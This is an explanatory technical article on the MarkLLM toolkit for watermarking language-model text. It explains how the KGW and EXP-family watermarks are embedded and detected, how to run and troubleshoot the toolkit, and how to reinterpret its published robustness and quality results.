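# MarkLLM: an open-source toolkit for watermarking text from language models

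## What MarkLLM is and how its two families of watermark work

MarkLLM is an open-source Python toolkit for watermarking text from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers cannot see the pattern, but a program with the right secret number, called the watermark key, can test a text for it. Users can generate watermarked text with MarkLLM, run the test, display the pattern word by word, and measure how well a watermarking method performs.

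Leyi Pan, Aiwei Liu and ten co-authors, from Tsinghua University and seven other institutions, released the toolkit in May 2024. They presented it that November in the demonstration track of EMNLP, a large natural language processing conference, in Miami. The code is released under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024) complained in *MarkLLM* that the code for the many published watermarking methods followed no common design, which made the methods hard to extend. The commands for running them also differed, so trying several on the same texts was laborious. Some settings appeared in several places, others were fixed in the code, and documentation was patchy. These problems make the methods harder to compare, because a difference between two methods' scores may come from the surrounding scripts. MarkLLM puts the methods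 behind one interface and gives each a single settings file.

The 2024 paper covers nine algorithms, seven in what it calls the KGW family and two in the Christ family. All nine add the watermark while the model is generating text, so anyone applying one needs control of the generation process. The toolkit did not cover methods that train a watermark into the model.

### How a language model picks a token

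A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the prompt and the text generated so far to compute a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

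KGW-family watermarks change the model's logits, and therefore the probabilities of the next token. Christ-family watermarks leave both unchanged and replace the random draw that selects each token with one that a key-holder can reconstruct. If a model is set to always output the most probable token, a KGW-family watermark can still work because the altered logits can change which token is most probable. A Christ-family watermark can't work there, since the model makes no random draw.

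### KGW: a secret list of favoured tokens

The letters KGW stand for Kirchenbauer, Geiping and Wen, the first three authors of the paper that introduced the method. In the keyed form that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe, each step of generation runs as follows:

1. The model computes its logits as usual.
2. A pseudorandom function turns the key and the preceding token into a seed. Such a function always gives the same output for the same input, but without the key its outputs look random.
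3. From the seed, a random number generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The program adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws the next token from the new probabilities.

The split changes whenever the preceding token changes, so the watermark does not favour the same words throughout a text.

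The detector needs the text and the key, but neither the prompt nor the model. For each token it recomputes the green list from the token before and checks which list the token is on. Call the number of green tokens G and the number of all tokens T. Someone writing without the key lands on the green list by chance, a share γ of the time, so G should average γT with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The z-score gives the distance from that average in standard deviations:

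z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

In a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone gives about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50 ≈ 7.07. If the detector counts 130, then z = 30 / 7.07 ≈ 4.24. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a cut-off of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000, so the detector flags this text. The lowest count it would flag is 129. With γ = 0.5, a text of fewer than 16 tokens cannot reach a z-score of 4 even if every token is green.

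The figure of 3 in 100,000 is valid only if each token is an independent coin toss, and repetition breaks that assumption. Suppose "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack". An article that uses the full name twenty times then gets twenty green tokens from a single toss, which could put human-written text over the cut-off. The remedy in the original paper is to count each pair of tokens only once.

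How many green tokens a marked text contains depends on its entropy, meaning how open the choice of the next token is. If the green tokens together had probability P before the change, the softmax gives them

P′ = e^δ · P / (e^δ · P + 1 − P)

afterwards. With δ = 2, e^δ is about 7.39. Where many words fit and the green ones hold half the probability, 0.50 rises to about 0.88. Where the model is nearly certain of one word and that word is red, the green tokens hold perhaps 0.01, which rises only to about 0.07. The red word still comes out 93 times in 100. That is the behaviour one wants after "Barack", since banning "Obama" would damage the text, but it leaves the detector little to count. If all 200 steps were as open as the 0.50 case, the text would contain about 176 green tokens on average, for a z-score near 10.8. If instead one word had probability 0.99 at every step, that word would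 be green about half the time. The average chance of a green token would then be 0.53 and the expected z-score about 1, which is well within the range of ordinary text.

Real text mixes the two. Kirchenbauer and colleagues ran the method with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2 on about 500 continuations of news-like text, each about 200 tokens long, from OPT-1.3B, a small model by today's standards. The texts had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them passed the cut-off. Most of the misses had low entropy. One, an ice-hockey report cluttered with time-zone listings, had a z of only 2.40. Another, in which the model reproduced an existing sports story almost word for word, had a z of −1.13. When the researchers excluded the quarter of the texts with the lowest entropy, the detector caught all the rest.

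A larger δ strengthens the mark but moves the text further from what the model would otherwise have produced. In the same experiments, 76.7% of marked texts scored over the cut-off at δ = 1 and 99.6% at δ = 5. The choice of seed involves a second trade-off. If the seed depends on one preceding token, an attacker can collect a lot of output, tabulate which words follow a given word too often, and partly reconstruct the green lists. Seeding from several preceding tokens makes this much harder, but then editing a single word changes the lists for several words after it. For this simple form of seeding, the original paper suggests using two or three tokens.

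### EXP: a draw that the key-holder can reconstruct

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, worked out the rule behind EXP in 2022 while on leave at OpenAI, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer there, built a prototype. Aaronson explained the rule the following spring on the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token, a pseudorandom function takes the key, the previous few tokens and the candidate, and returns a number r between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

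Suppose there are two candidates with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, and the function returns r = 0.5 for the first and r = 0.8 for the second. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.315 and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.572, so the program picks the second token, although the model gave it a lower probability. An improbable token has a large exponent, which pushes its value towards zero unless r is very close to 1, so the program rarely picks one.

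The detector cannot compute p without the prompt, but it needs only r, which it recomputes for each token in the text. It gives each token a score of ln(1/(1−r)), so the token in the example scores ln(1/(1−0.8)) ≈ 1.61. In unmarked text r is a random number between 0 and 1, and the score averages exactly 1. In marked text the rule has favored high r, so the average is higher, especially where the model had more freedom. The average is 1 for a token that was certain, 1.5 for a token with probability one half and about 2.93 for a token with probability one tenth. Over 200 tokens, unmarked text totals about 200 with a standard deviation of about 14. Marked text made of 200 even choices between two tokens would total about 300, seven standard deviations higher.

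EXP thus depends on entropy, as KGW does, and can barely mark predictable text such as a list of the first 200 prime numbers. Aaronson told AXRP that the number of tokens the detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token, so halving the entropy quadruples the text required.

EXP is distinctive because, averaged over all possible keys, it picks each token exactly as often as the model's probabilities prescribe. In the two-token example, the two r values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 over random keys. The program picks the second token when r₂^(1/0.4) exceeds r₁^(1/0.6), which is the same as r₁ < r₂^1.5. For a given r₂ this happens with probability r₂^1.5, and the average of r₂^1.5 between 0 and 1 is 1/2.5 = 0.4, the model's probability for the second token. The same holds for any number of tokens. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one with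 the smallest −ln(r)/p, which follows an exponential distribution with rate p. Among independent exponential variables, each is the smallest with a probability equal to its share of the total rate. The rates add up to 1, so that share is p.

Programmers may know the same rule as the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a particular kind of random noise to the logarithm of each probability and picks the option with the largest sum. *Watermarking in vLLM* (Rialland, Veitner and Ruiz, 2026) illustrates it with three candidate words that have probabilities of 18%, 57% and 25%. Over 20,000 draws, the words are chosen in close to those proportions. Aaronson, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, recalls that people found it counterintuitive that the probabilities stay the same and only the way they are used changes.

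A property that holds when averaged over all possible keys may not hold in practice, because an operator normally keeps one key. With the key fixed, the same preceding tokens always produce the same r values, and if the probabilities are also similar, the program tends to make the same choice again. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. They asked Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, for various lists, and computed r from the previous token only. The lists became highly repetitive because their items follow the same comma or line break each time. Computing r from more tokens reduced the repetition considerably, but some outputs were still noticeably repetitive with four tokens.

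Their own scheme, which MarkLLM includes as EXP-Edit, takes the r values from a long list of random numbers shared by the operator and the detector. The list has one set of numbers per position, and generation works through it in order regardless of the text. A text no longer than the list then has exactly the distribution of ordinary model output, and a random starting point keeps repeated prompts from producing the same answer every time. Using a fixed list makes detection harder, because an edited or cropped text no longer lines up with it and the detector has to search for the best fit between the two. The detector allows for inserted and deleted tokens using edit distance, a standard measure of how many such changes separate two sequences. It then compares the fit with the fits for freshly drawn random lists. If hardly any of those match the text as well as the real one, the text is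 probably marked. The search takes longer as the shared list grows.

A watermark that leaves the probabilities alone also depends on how much entropy the model's output already has. Kuditipudi and colleagues measured this as one minus the probability of each chosen token, averaged over a text. The result was 0.67 for OPT-1.3B and 0.59 for LLaMA-7B, but only 0.28 for Alpaca-7B. On the first two models, EXP-Edit needed slightly less text than KGW with δ = 2 to reach the same confidence. On Alpaca-7B, KGW did clearly better, largely because its changes to the logits had made the answers less predictable. Chatbots are instruction-following models like Alpaca, so the Alpaca result is probably the better guide to how the two families compare in everyday use, though one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is weak evidence.

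### What the label "Christ family" covers

MarkLLM names its second family after Christ, Gunn and Zamir, who wrote *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). The nine algorithms in the 2024 MarkLLM paper do not include their scheme, and EXP and EXP-Edit represent the family instead. Although the family bears their name, Aaronson's rule came first, and they discuss it as earlier work.

Their scheme works on a model that outputs only zeros and ones. To use it with an ordinary model, the program writes each token as a string of bits, about 17 for GPT-4's vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, and generates the bits one by one. For each bit, the key supplies a number u between 0 and 1, and the program outputs a one if u is at most the model's probability of a one, and a zero otherwise. The detector scores a one as ln(1/u) and a zero as ln(1/(1−u)). As with EXP, unmarked text averages 1 per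 step and marked text averages more, by an amount proportional to the entropy.

The larger difference is how the scheme avoids reusing random numbers. Christ and colleagues let the model begin each answer with truly random draws and track how much randomness has gone into the text. Once the total passes a threshold, that opening passage and the key together serve as the seed for everything after it. Two answers will almost never share such an opening, which lets them prove that nobody without the key can feasibly tell the marked model from the original, even after sending it any number of chosen prompts. By their account, Aaronson's scheme guarantees this only if no two outputs share a passage of a certain length. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that the stronger guarantee makes the mark more fragile, because the seeding passages have to be long and changing any one token in such a passage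 destroys the mark that depends on it.

A MarkLLM result for the "Christ family" is therefore a result for EXP or EXP-Edit, and the proof of undetectability does not carry over to it. Numbers for "EXP" also describe different watermarks depending on the paper. Pan and colleagues use the name for Aaronson's rule, with r computed from the preceding tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues use it for the version with the shared list of random numbers but without edit distance, and they call Aaronson's version "EXP-hash".

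## Choosing, running and viewing a watermark

To use MarkLLM, a person needs a language model they can load on their own machine. Watermarks of this kind typically require access to the logits, as *UniMark* (2025) points out, so they don't work with models available only through a closed interface, such as GPT-5. The example in the README of MarkLLM's code repository uses the small open model OPT-1.3B and takes about a dozen lines of Python.

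### One run from start to finish

The script first loads the model with Transformers, the Hugging Face library for running open models, and wraps it in a `TransformersConfig` object, which also holds the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens and numbers them), the vocabulary size and the generation settings. For OPT-1.3B, Pan and colleagues set the vocabulary size to 50,272, allow 200 new tokens, turn on random sampling and prevent the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens. Anyone who uses another model has to change the vocabulary size as well.

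Next, `AutoWatermark.load` takes the name of an algorithm, such as `KGW`, and the path of its settings file, `config/KGW.json`. It returns a ready-to-use object. The settings file contains every parameter of the algorithm that a user may change, including γ. To switch from KGW to EXP, the user changes only the name and the path in the script.

Whatever the algorithm, the object offers the same four functions:

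- `generate_watermarked_text` continues a prompt with the watermark on.
- `generate_unwatermarked_text` continues it with the watermark off, for comparison.
- `detect_watermark` tests a text and returns a verdict, usually with a score.
- `get_data_for_visualization` returns the tokens and a value for each, ready for display.

For the prompt "Good Morning.", Pan and colleagues report a score of 9.29 for the marked text and −0.84 for the unmarked one. With γ = 0.5, these z-scores correspond to 167 and 95 green tokens out of 202. The total is slightly more than the 200 tokens the model wrote, which suggests that the detector also counted the prompt. (The prompt has three tokens, and the first has no predecessor to seed its green list.)

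Two extra tokens hardly change the z-score, but a long prompt lowers it. Suppose the model writes 200 tokens, 165 of them green, for a z-score of 9.2. If the user leaves a 200-token prompt in front of that text, the prompt adds about 100 green tokens by chance, and the score drops to 6.5. The toolkit's example tests remove the prompt with `TruncatePromptTextEditor`, but anyone who calls the detector directly has to remove it themselves.

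Each algorithm has its own Python class behind the four functions, so a developer can extend one without affecting the others. Every class has a set of parameters and a set of helper functions. Only the KGW family also has a logits processor, which is code that Transformers runs at every step after the model computes its logits and before the next token is chosen. A KGW-family watermark can therefore use Transformers' ordinary generation function with one step added.

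A Christ-family watermark replaces the draw, so it can't use the usual sampling code in the Transformers library. That code includes top-k filtering, which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, but the Christ family lacked this option until a contributor wrote a separate version in July 2024. Anyone comparing the two families should check that the sampling settings take effect in both.

### Choosing among the nine original algorithms

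KGW and EXP are the baselines of their families. The other seven each address a particular weakness.

| Algorithm | Problem it addresses | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| KGW | Baseline | Favours a green list that changes with the preceding tokens |
| EXP | Baseline | Leaves the probabilities alone and uses a keyed draw |
| Unigram | Editing | Uses one fixed green list for all text |
| SWEET | Low entropy, as in program code | Marks and counts only tokens whose entropy is above a cut-off |
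| EWD | Low entropy | Marks as KGW does, then gives high-entropy tokens more weight in detection |
| SIR | Rewording | Derives the favoured tokens from the meaning of the preceding text |
| X-SIR | Translation | Works like SIR, but treats words that translate each other alike |
| UPV | Detection by outsiders | Uses separate neural networks for marking and detecting |
| EXP-Edit | Inserted and deleted words | Aligns the text with a shared list of random numbers |

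In KGW with a one-token seed, replacing a word affects two tokens. The new word may be red, and the next word is checked against a different green list. Unigram avoids the second effect because it favours the same words everywhere, but this also makes its list easier for an attacker to reconstruct.

SWEET and EWD address tokens that the model had little choice about. For example, a 200-token piece of code might have 50 open choices, where the watermark makes 88% of tokens green, and 150 nearly forced ones, where 53% are green. KGW's detector would count about 124 green tokens, for a z-score of 3.3, and miss the text at a cut-off of 4. A detector that counts only the 50 open choices would find 44 green tokens, for a z-score of 5.4. However, it has to run a language model over the text to identify the open choices, while KGW's detector does not need one.

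SIR, X-SIR and UPV depend on trained neural networks. SIR's network chooses which tokens to favour from a numerical summary of the meaning of the text so far, so replacing a word with a synonym should change which tokens it favours very little. With UPV, an operator can publish the detecting network and keep the marking network private. According to Pan and colleagues, UPV returns yes or no without a threshold, so a user can't adjust a cut-off to trade missed watermarked texts against false alarms.

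For ordinary prose with no special requirements, KGW is the sensible first choice, because its score is easy to interpret and its detector takes little compute. Kirchenbauer's team published a guide to settings in August 2023, which ecosyste.ms reproduces. They recommend γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, or a lower δ if the quality of the text suffers. They also recommend seeding from four tokens with the "selfhash" scheme, in which the candidate token itself contributes to the seed. MarkLLM has included selfhash since July 2024.

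The same guide tells users to replace the default key before any real deployment. The default key is in a public repository, so anyone can use it to detect or forge the watermark.

### Additions since the 2024 paper

The README has a dated list of changes, many of them by contributors whom the list thanks by name. The main new watermarks up to the end of 2024 were these:

- **ITS-Edit (July)** uses a different keyed draw from EXP-Edit and the same kind of alignment.
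- **DiPmark (August) and Unbiased (October)** alter the probabilities at each step in such a way that the changes cancel out when averaged over keys.
- **TS-Watermark (1 November)** uses trained networks to set γ and δ separately for each token.
- **SynthID-Text (3 November)**, from Google DeepMind, runs a tournament among candidate tokens, with keyed random numbers deciding each round. MarkLLM offers three ways of scoring it. A version that distorts the probabilities for a stronger mark followed on 21 November.

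The toolkit gained Permute-and-Flip, a different rule for drawing tokens, in March 2025. MorphMark, added in May, strengthens the watermark where green tokens already have much of the probability and weakens it where they have little. Adaptive Watermark and k-SemStamp followed in July. IE, added on 17 September, uses a small trained model to predict which tokens had high entropy, so unlike SWEET and EWD, it doesn't need the original language model for detection. SemStamp was added on 22 September.

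The team's web page *Why is Watermarking Technology Important?* lists 18 algorithms, counting EXP and its variant EXPGumbel as one. With IE and SemStamp, the total is 20, more than double the number in the paper.

As of March 2026, the last entry in Pan and colleagues' list of changes was SemStamp. The code has changed since then, most recently on 5 September 2026, according to beam's *Is THU-BPM/MarkLLM still actively maintained?* (2026). The site, which tracks activity on software projects, rated MarkLLM as "stalling" in October. The September change could be anything from a new method to a corrected typo, so it is weak evidence of new watermarks.

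Several of the additions do not fit clearly into either the KGW or the Christ family. Unbiased and DiPmark alter the probabilities, as KGW does, but preserve them on average, as EXP does. In one version of Unbiased, added in February 2025, the key is used to put all the probability on a single token, which has the same effect as using the key to draw a token. SynthID-Text is also hard to classify, since a program can run its tournament as a series of draws or compute the equivalent changes to the probabilities.

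SemStamp and k-SemStamp belong to neither family because they mark whole sentences. A neural network converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the method divides the space of possible meanings into regions. The key and the preceding sentence determine which regions the next sentence may fall in. The model writes candidate sentences until one falls in an allowed region, so the method doesn't need to change the logits or how individual tokens are drawn. Rewording a sentence often leaves it in the same region.

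The detector for such a method counts sentences, and a 200-token passage may contain only ten. If half the regions are allowed each time and all ten sentences are correct, the z-score is only 3.16. Reaching 4 requires sixteen correct sentences out of sixteen. Settings and results for token-level methods are therefore a poor guide to these two.

### Viewing the mark

MarkLLM's visualizers turn a text into an image in which each token has a coloured background. For the KGW family, `DiscreteVisualizer` colours each token green or red according to the list it is on. An option also shows each token's weight in detection, which is useful for methods such as EWD that weight tokens unequally.

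For the Christ family, `ContinuousVisualizer` shades each token on a scale from 0 to 1, with darker shades for tokens that match the key's random numbers more closely. EXP's score for a token, s = ln(1/(1−r)), has no upper limit, so Pan and colleagues convert it with m = s/(s+1). A token with r = 0.8 scores 1.61 and gets a shade of 0.62, while one with r = 0.99 scores 4.61 and gets 0.82.

The images show where in a text the signal lies. If a person writes an introduction and pastes marked text below it, the introduction will be an even mix of red and green and the pasted text mostly green. A passage with forced wording, such as a quotation or a list of names, will appear as a red-and-green patch inside marked text. An image can also help explain a surprising score, for example by showing that one repeated phrase supplied most of the green tokens.

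The image doesn't show whether the pattern is statistically significant. A text that is 60% green looks much the same at any length, but 12 green tokens out of 20 give a z-score of 0.9, while 240 out of 400 give 4.0. Chance also produces streaks. In 200 unmarked tokens with γ = 0.5, the longest unbroken run of green is typically about seven tokens. Someone who tests only the greenest stretch of an image will wrongly detect watermarks in human writing.

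Christ-family images are harder still to judge by eye. The average shade works out at 0.40 in unmarked text and 0.53 in watermarked text made entirely of even choices between two tokens. Over 200 tokens, the detector can easily pick up that difference, but a reader sees only a slight darkening amid large variation from token to token. The score from `detect_watermark` should decide whether the text is watermarked, and the image can then help explain the result.

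### Common faults and their signs

The most confusing fault is a score near zero, with no error message, for a text that the user knows to be marked. The usual cause is a mismatch between generation and detection. *What is LLM watermarking?*, an interactive demonstration, explains that the detector must have the seed that the generator used. For KGW, the number of preceding tokens in the seed and the vocabulary size must also match, or the detector will compute unrelated green lists. A different tokenizer has the same effect because it splits and numbers the text differently. δ can differ because KGW's detector does not use it.

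Hardware can also cause a mismatch, because PyTorch, the library MarkLLM runs on, does not guarantee that a CPU and a GPU will produce the same random numbers from the same seed. A quick check is to generate and test a text in one session with the same watermark object. If the score is high in that session but drops sharply when another script tests the saved text, the two set-ups differ.

The README's example uses a minimum length that doesn't fit its prompt. It sets `max_new_tokens` to 200 and `min_length` to 230. In Transformers, `max_new_tokens` counts only the tokens the model generates, while `min_length` also counts the prompt. These values suit the experiments in the MarkLLM paper, where each prompt has 30 tokens, so every output is exactly 200 tokens long. The README's prompt, "Good Morning.", is so short that the total can never reach 230, so the model can't end its answer before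 the 200-token limit and often stops mid-sentence. With a 150-token prompt, the same setting guarantees only 80 new tokens. Users who want a fixed length can set `min_length` to the length of their prompt plus `max_new_tokens`, and others can leave it out.

Other faults stop the program at once:

- **A missing model file.** The team moved the trained networks for methods such as SIR and UPV to a separate Hugging Face repository, Generative-Watermark-Toolkits. Users have to download them into the `model/` folder, at the path that the settings file gives.
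- **A failed import with EXP-Edit or ITS-Edit.** Both use code in Cython, a faster relative of Python, which the user must compile first. The README gives the command for EXP-Edit and the folder for the resulting file.
- **A module that Python can't find.** The scripts in the `test/` and `evaluation/examples/` folders work only after the user has added the project's folder to the `PYTHONPATH` variable.
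- **An unknown name.** The README's example for measuring text quality uses `LlamaTokenizer` without importing it. The paper also misspells one visualizer as `DiscreetVisualizer`.

Installing MarkLLM with `pip`, Python's package installer, is simpler but gives an old version. The package can load KGW without a settings file, which is convenient for a first try. As of spring 2025, Pan and colleagues had last uploaded a version around October 2024, before the toolkit included SynthID-Text. They numbered that upload 0.1.5 and an earlier one 0.2.0, so `pip`, which picks the highest number by default, would install the earlier one. Version 0.2.0 also requires exact old releases of OpenAI's client (0.28) and the image library Pillow (9.4.0), which can clash with newer software on the same machine. The later algorithms are available in the repository, which is best installed in a fresh Python environment.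 The README named Python 3.9 in January 2025 and 3.10 by March 2026.

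## Testing detection, resistance to editing and text quality

To measure how often a detector makes mistakes, a user has to run it on many watermarked and unwatermarked texts and count the errors, because a high score on one text is little evidence of the detector's error rate. MarkLLM's evaluation module automates this, and Pan and colleagues used it to compare the nine original algorithms.

### The tools and pipelines

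The 2024 paper describes 12 tools. Two calculate success rates. `FundamentalSuccessRateCalculator` uses a fixed cut-off, while `DynamicThresholdSuccessRateCalculator` sets the cut-off from the detector's scores. Five tools edit texts. One deletes words, two replace words with synonyms (one takes context into account), and two paraphrase whole texts, one with an OpenAI model and the other with Dipper, a model built for paraphrasing. The other five measure quality. The change list in the project's README also includes a random-walk attack (June 2024), a back-translation attack (July 2024) and a watermark-stealing attack (September 2025).

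MarkLLM connects its tools through pipelines. One detection pipeline takes prompts from a dataset, has the model continue them with the watermark on, applies any editors the user has listed, and runs the detector. A second runs the detector on unmarked texts, and a calculator compares the two sets of scores. Three other pipelines test text quality. The first measures marked and unmarked texts directly, the second compares both with a reference such as a human translation, and the third uses an outside judge such as GPT-4.

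MarkLLM includes scripts that run the whole sequence. The detection script, `assess_detectability.py`, takes the name of an algorithm, the measures to report and a rule for choosing the cut-off. For example, with the rule `target_fpr` and a value of 0.01, it chooses the cut-off at which the detector flags 1% of unmarked texts (the false positive rate, or FPR) and reports the share of marked texts flagged (the true positive rate, or TPR).

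### The 2024 experiment

For the main tests, Pan and colleagues used Meta's 2023 model Llama-7B and C4, a large collection of web pages. The first 30 tokens of a page served as the prompt, and the model wrote the next 200. Each algorithm produced 200 watermarked texts. The 200 unwatermarked texts were the original C4 pages, written by people.

The results are a historical baseline, since Llama-7B and the GPT-3.5 paraphraser are several generations old. Pan and colleagues describe the numbers as preliminary because they tried only one group of settings per algorithm. The printed settings for SIR and X-SIR also don't fully match the experiment. They use word mappings for OPT-1.3B, whose vocabulary has 50,272 entries, while Llama-7B's vocabulary has 32,000. The appendix probably reproduces the toolkit's default files, and anyone repeating the test on Llama-7B would need different mappings.

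### Detection of unedited text

| Algorithm | TPR at 1% FPR | F1 at 1% FPR | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| EXP | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| EXP-Edit | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| SIR | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| X-SIR | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.970 |

Unigram, SWEET and EWD match KGW in the first two columns. UPV, which returns only yes or no, has no entry in those columns, and its best F1 is 0.995. Pan and colleagues conclude that F1 exceeds 0.99 on unedited text, which is true of most of the algorithms but not of X-SIR.

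The F1 score combines missed texts and false alarms in one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of marked texts the detector flags, FP the number of unmarked texts it flags, and FN the number of marked texts it misses. With 200 unmarked texts, an FPR of 1% means two false alarms, so a detector that finds all 200 marked texts has an F1 of 400/402 = 0.995, the highest possible at that FPR. At an FPR of 10%, the maximum is 400/420 = 0.952, which KGW reaches. This score is lower because the test allows 18 more false alarms, not because KGW detects fewer marked texts.

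The same arithmetic shows a small irregularity in EXP-Edit's results. Its TPR of 0.995 and F1 of 0.990 fit three false alarms, an FPR of 1.5%. This is probably because EXP-Edit compares each text with only 100 random lists, so its scores move in steps of about one percentage point and several texts can tie at the cut-off.

A perfect result on 200 texts is weak evidence that the false positive rate is very low. If the true rate were 1.5%, a test of 200 unmarked texts would still produce no false alarms about one time in twenty. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 unmarked texts with no false alarms. Human-written texts are easy to add because the model doesn't have to generate them.

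The dynamic threshold also makes the results somewhat optimistic, because the calculator chooses the cut-off using the same texts on which it reports the success rate. A cut-off that wrongly flags two of 200 unmarked texts might flag anywhere from 0.1% to 3.6% of new ones. A stricter test would set the cut-off on one group of unmarked texts and measure the false positive rate (FPR) on another.

These figures also don't apply to `detect_watermark` when it uses the cut-off in the settings file. For KGW that cut-off is a z-score of 4, which is strict, but for EXP-Edit the printed file has a p-value of 0.2. A p-value is the chance that unmarked text would match the key at least as well as the text being tested, so the FPR with this default should be about 20%, compared with 1.5% in the experiment.

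### Detection after editing

In the editing tests, the tools deleted 30% of the words, replaced up to half of them with synonyms, or paraphrased the whole text. Pan and colleagues report the TPR and F1 for each case but not the FPR. With equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, a reader can recover it:

FPR = 2 × TPR / F1 − TPR − 1

KGW has a TPR of 0.835 and an F1 of 0.803 after GPT-3.5 paraphrases the text. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1.670 / 0.803 − 1.835 ≈ 0.24, or about 49 false alarms among 200 human-written texts. The last column below is calculated the same way and is approximate because it relies on rounded figures.

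| Algorithm | TPR, words deleted | TPR, GPT-3.5 paraphrase | F1, GPT-3.5 paraphrase | Implied FPR, GPT-3.5 paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 0.980 | 0.835 | 0.803 | 24% |
| Unigram | 1.000 | 0.901 | 0.932 | 3% |
| SIR | 0.950 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 4% |
| EXP | 0.975 | 0.763 | 0.772 | 21% |
| EXP-Edit | 0.995 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 10% |

Word deletion does little harm to any of these methods, and the implied FPR for KGW is only 1%. Paraphrasing produces larger differences, though how large they look depends partly on the FPR, which has no column in the table. Unigram is well ahead of KGW on both measures, with a TPR about seven points higher and roughly an eighth as many false alarms. KGW and EXP are harder to rank because KGW detects more marked texts but also flags more unmarked ones. Comparing them would require both TPRs at the same FPR.

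The TPR can mislead when read alone. KGW's TPR is higher with Dipper (0.860) than with GPT-3.5, but its F1 is lower (0.785). The two Dipper figures imply an FPR of 33%, so the higher TPR doesn't show that the watermark survived better.

These false alarm rates result from the calculator's "best" rule, which picks the cut-off with the highest F1 regardless of the FPR. This rule can be lenient. *Optimal Thresholding of Classifiers to Maximize F1 Measure* shows that if a detector's output is an accurate probability, the cut-off that maximizes F1 is half the best achievable F1. With a best F1 of 0.80, such a detector would flag any text with more than a 40% chance of being watermarked. A detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.667 on this test, so 0.785 is a weaker result than it appears.

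KGW's z-scores for unmarked text should roughly follow a bell curve around zero, and 24% of such a curve lies above 0.7. The "best" cut-off after GPT-3.5 paraphrasing was therefore probably near 0.7, compared with 4 in KGW's settings file. At 4, the detector would raise almost no false alarms but would miss many more of the paraphrased texts, though the published figures aren't enough to tell how many.

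The experiment also has equal numbers of marked and unmarked texts, which few real collections do. Suppose 100 of 1,000 student essays contain KGW-marked text that GPT-3.5 has paraphrased. At the rates in the table, the detector would flag about 84 of these 100 and wrongly flag about 220 of the other 900. About 28% of the flagged essays would contain the watermark, compared with 77% of the flagged texts in the experiment.

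Pan and colleagues edited only the marked texts. In MarkLLM's README example, too, the pipeline for marked texts includes `WordDeletion(ratio=0.3)`, while the one for unmarked texts has an empty list of editors. This tests whether a detector can tell edited marked text from unedited human writing, but not how often it raises false alarms on human writing that someone has paraphrased with an AI tool. Such paraphrasing is common, and it puts an accused student in a difficult position. A user can test for these false alarms by putting the same editor in both lists.

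The published table has two other oddities. With 200 texts, every TPR should be a multiple of 0.005, but Unigram's 0.901 and EXP's 0.763 are not. Some of the tests must have used a different number of texts, which makes the implied FPRs for those rows less certain. The stranger oddity is that UPV's implied FPR rises from 1% after word deletion to about 18% after GPT-3.5 paraphrasing. Its detector is supposed to have no adjustable cut-off, so its FPR on the same unedited texts should stay the same however the marked texts are edited. Perhaps these tests used another way of detecting UPV, since its settings file has a field for the detection mode, or perhaps the unmarked texts changed between tests.

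Small gaps between methods mean little. With 200 texts, a TPR near 0.84 has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so the results after GPT-3.5 paraphrasing for KGW (0.835), SWEET (0.845) and EWD (0.852) are indistinguishable.

### Text quality

| Text | Perplexity | Code problems solved, out of 100 | BLEU (translation) | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 8.24 | 43 | 31.8 | – |
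| KGW | 13.55 | 34 | 28.2 | 0.31 |
| EWD | 13.40 | 34 | 28.2 | 0.30 |
| Unigram | 13.72 | 32 | 26.1 | 0.33 |
| UPV | 10.57 | 37 | 28.3 | 0.31 |
| EXP | 19.60 | 20 | – | – |
| EXP-Edit | 21.59 | 14 | – | – |

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here Llama-2-13B, predicts a text. A value of 8 means that, on average, the model predicted each token as well as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity depends on the scoring model, so the output of the README example, which uses Llama-7B, isn't comparable with the table.

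The perplexity of 8.24 is for the original C4 pages, written by people, while the 13.55 is for KGW-watermarked text from a small model, so some unknown part of the gap would be there without any watermark. The README example also uses human text as the unmarked baseline, setting its source to `'natural'`. Llama-2-13B may have seen some C4 pages during training, which would lower their perplexity. To isolate the watermark's effect, a tester needs unmarked output from the same model, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

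Comparisons between two watermarks avoid this problem, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce. KGW and EWD mark text in the same way and differ only in detection, so the gap between their perplexities, 13.55 and 13.40, is due to chance and gives a rough idea of how much chance matters. Unigram at 13.72 and SWEET at 13.75 are about as close to KGW as EWD is, so the table gives no reason to prefer any of the four for fluency. UPV at 10.57 and EXP at 19.60 differ from KGW by much more.

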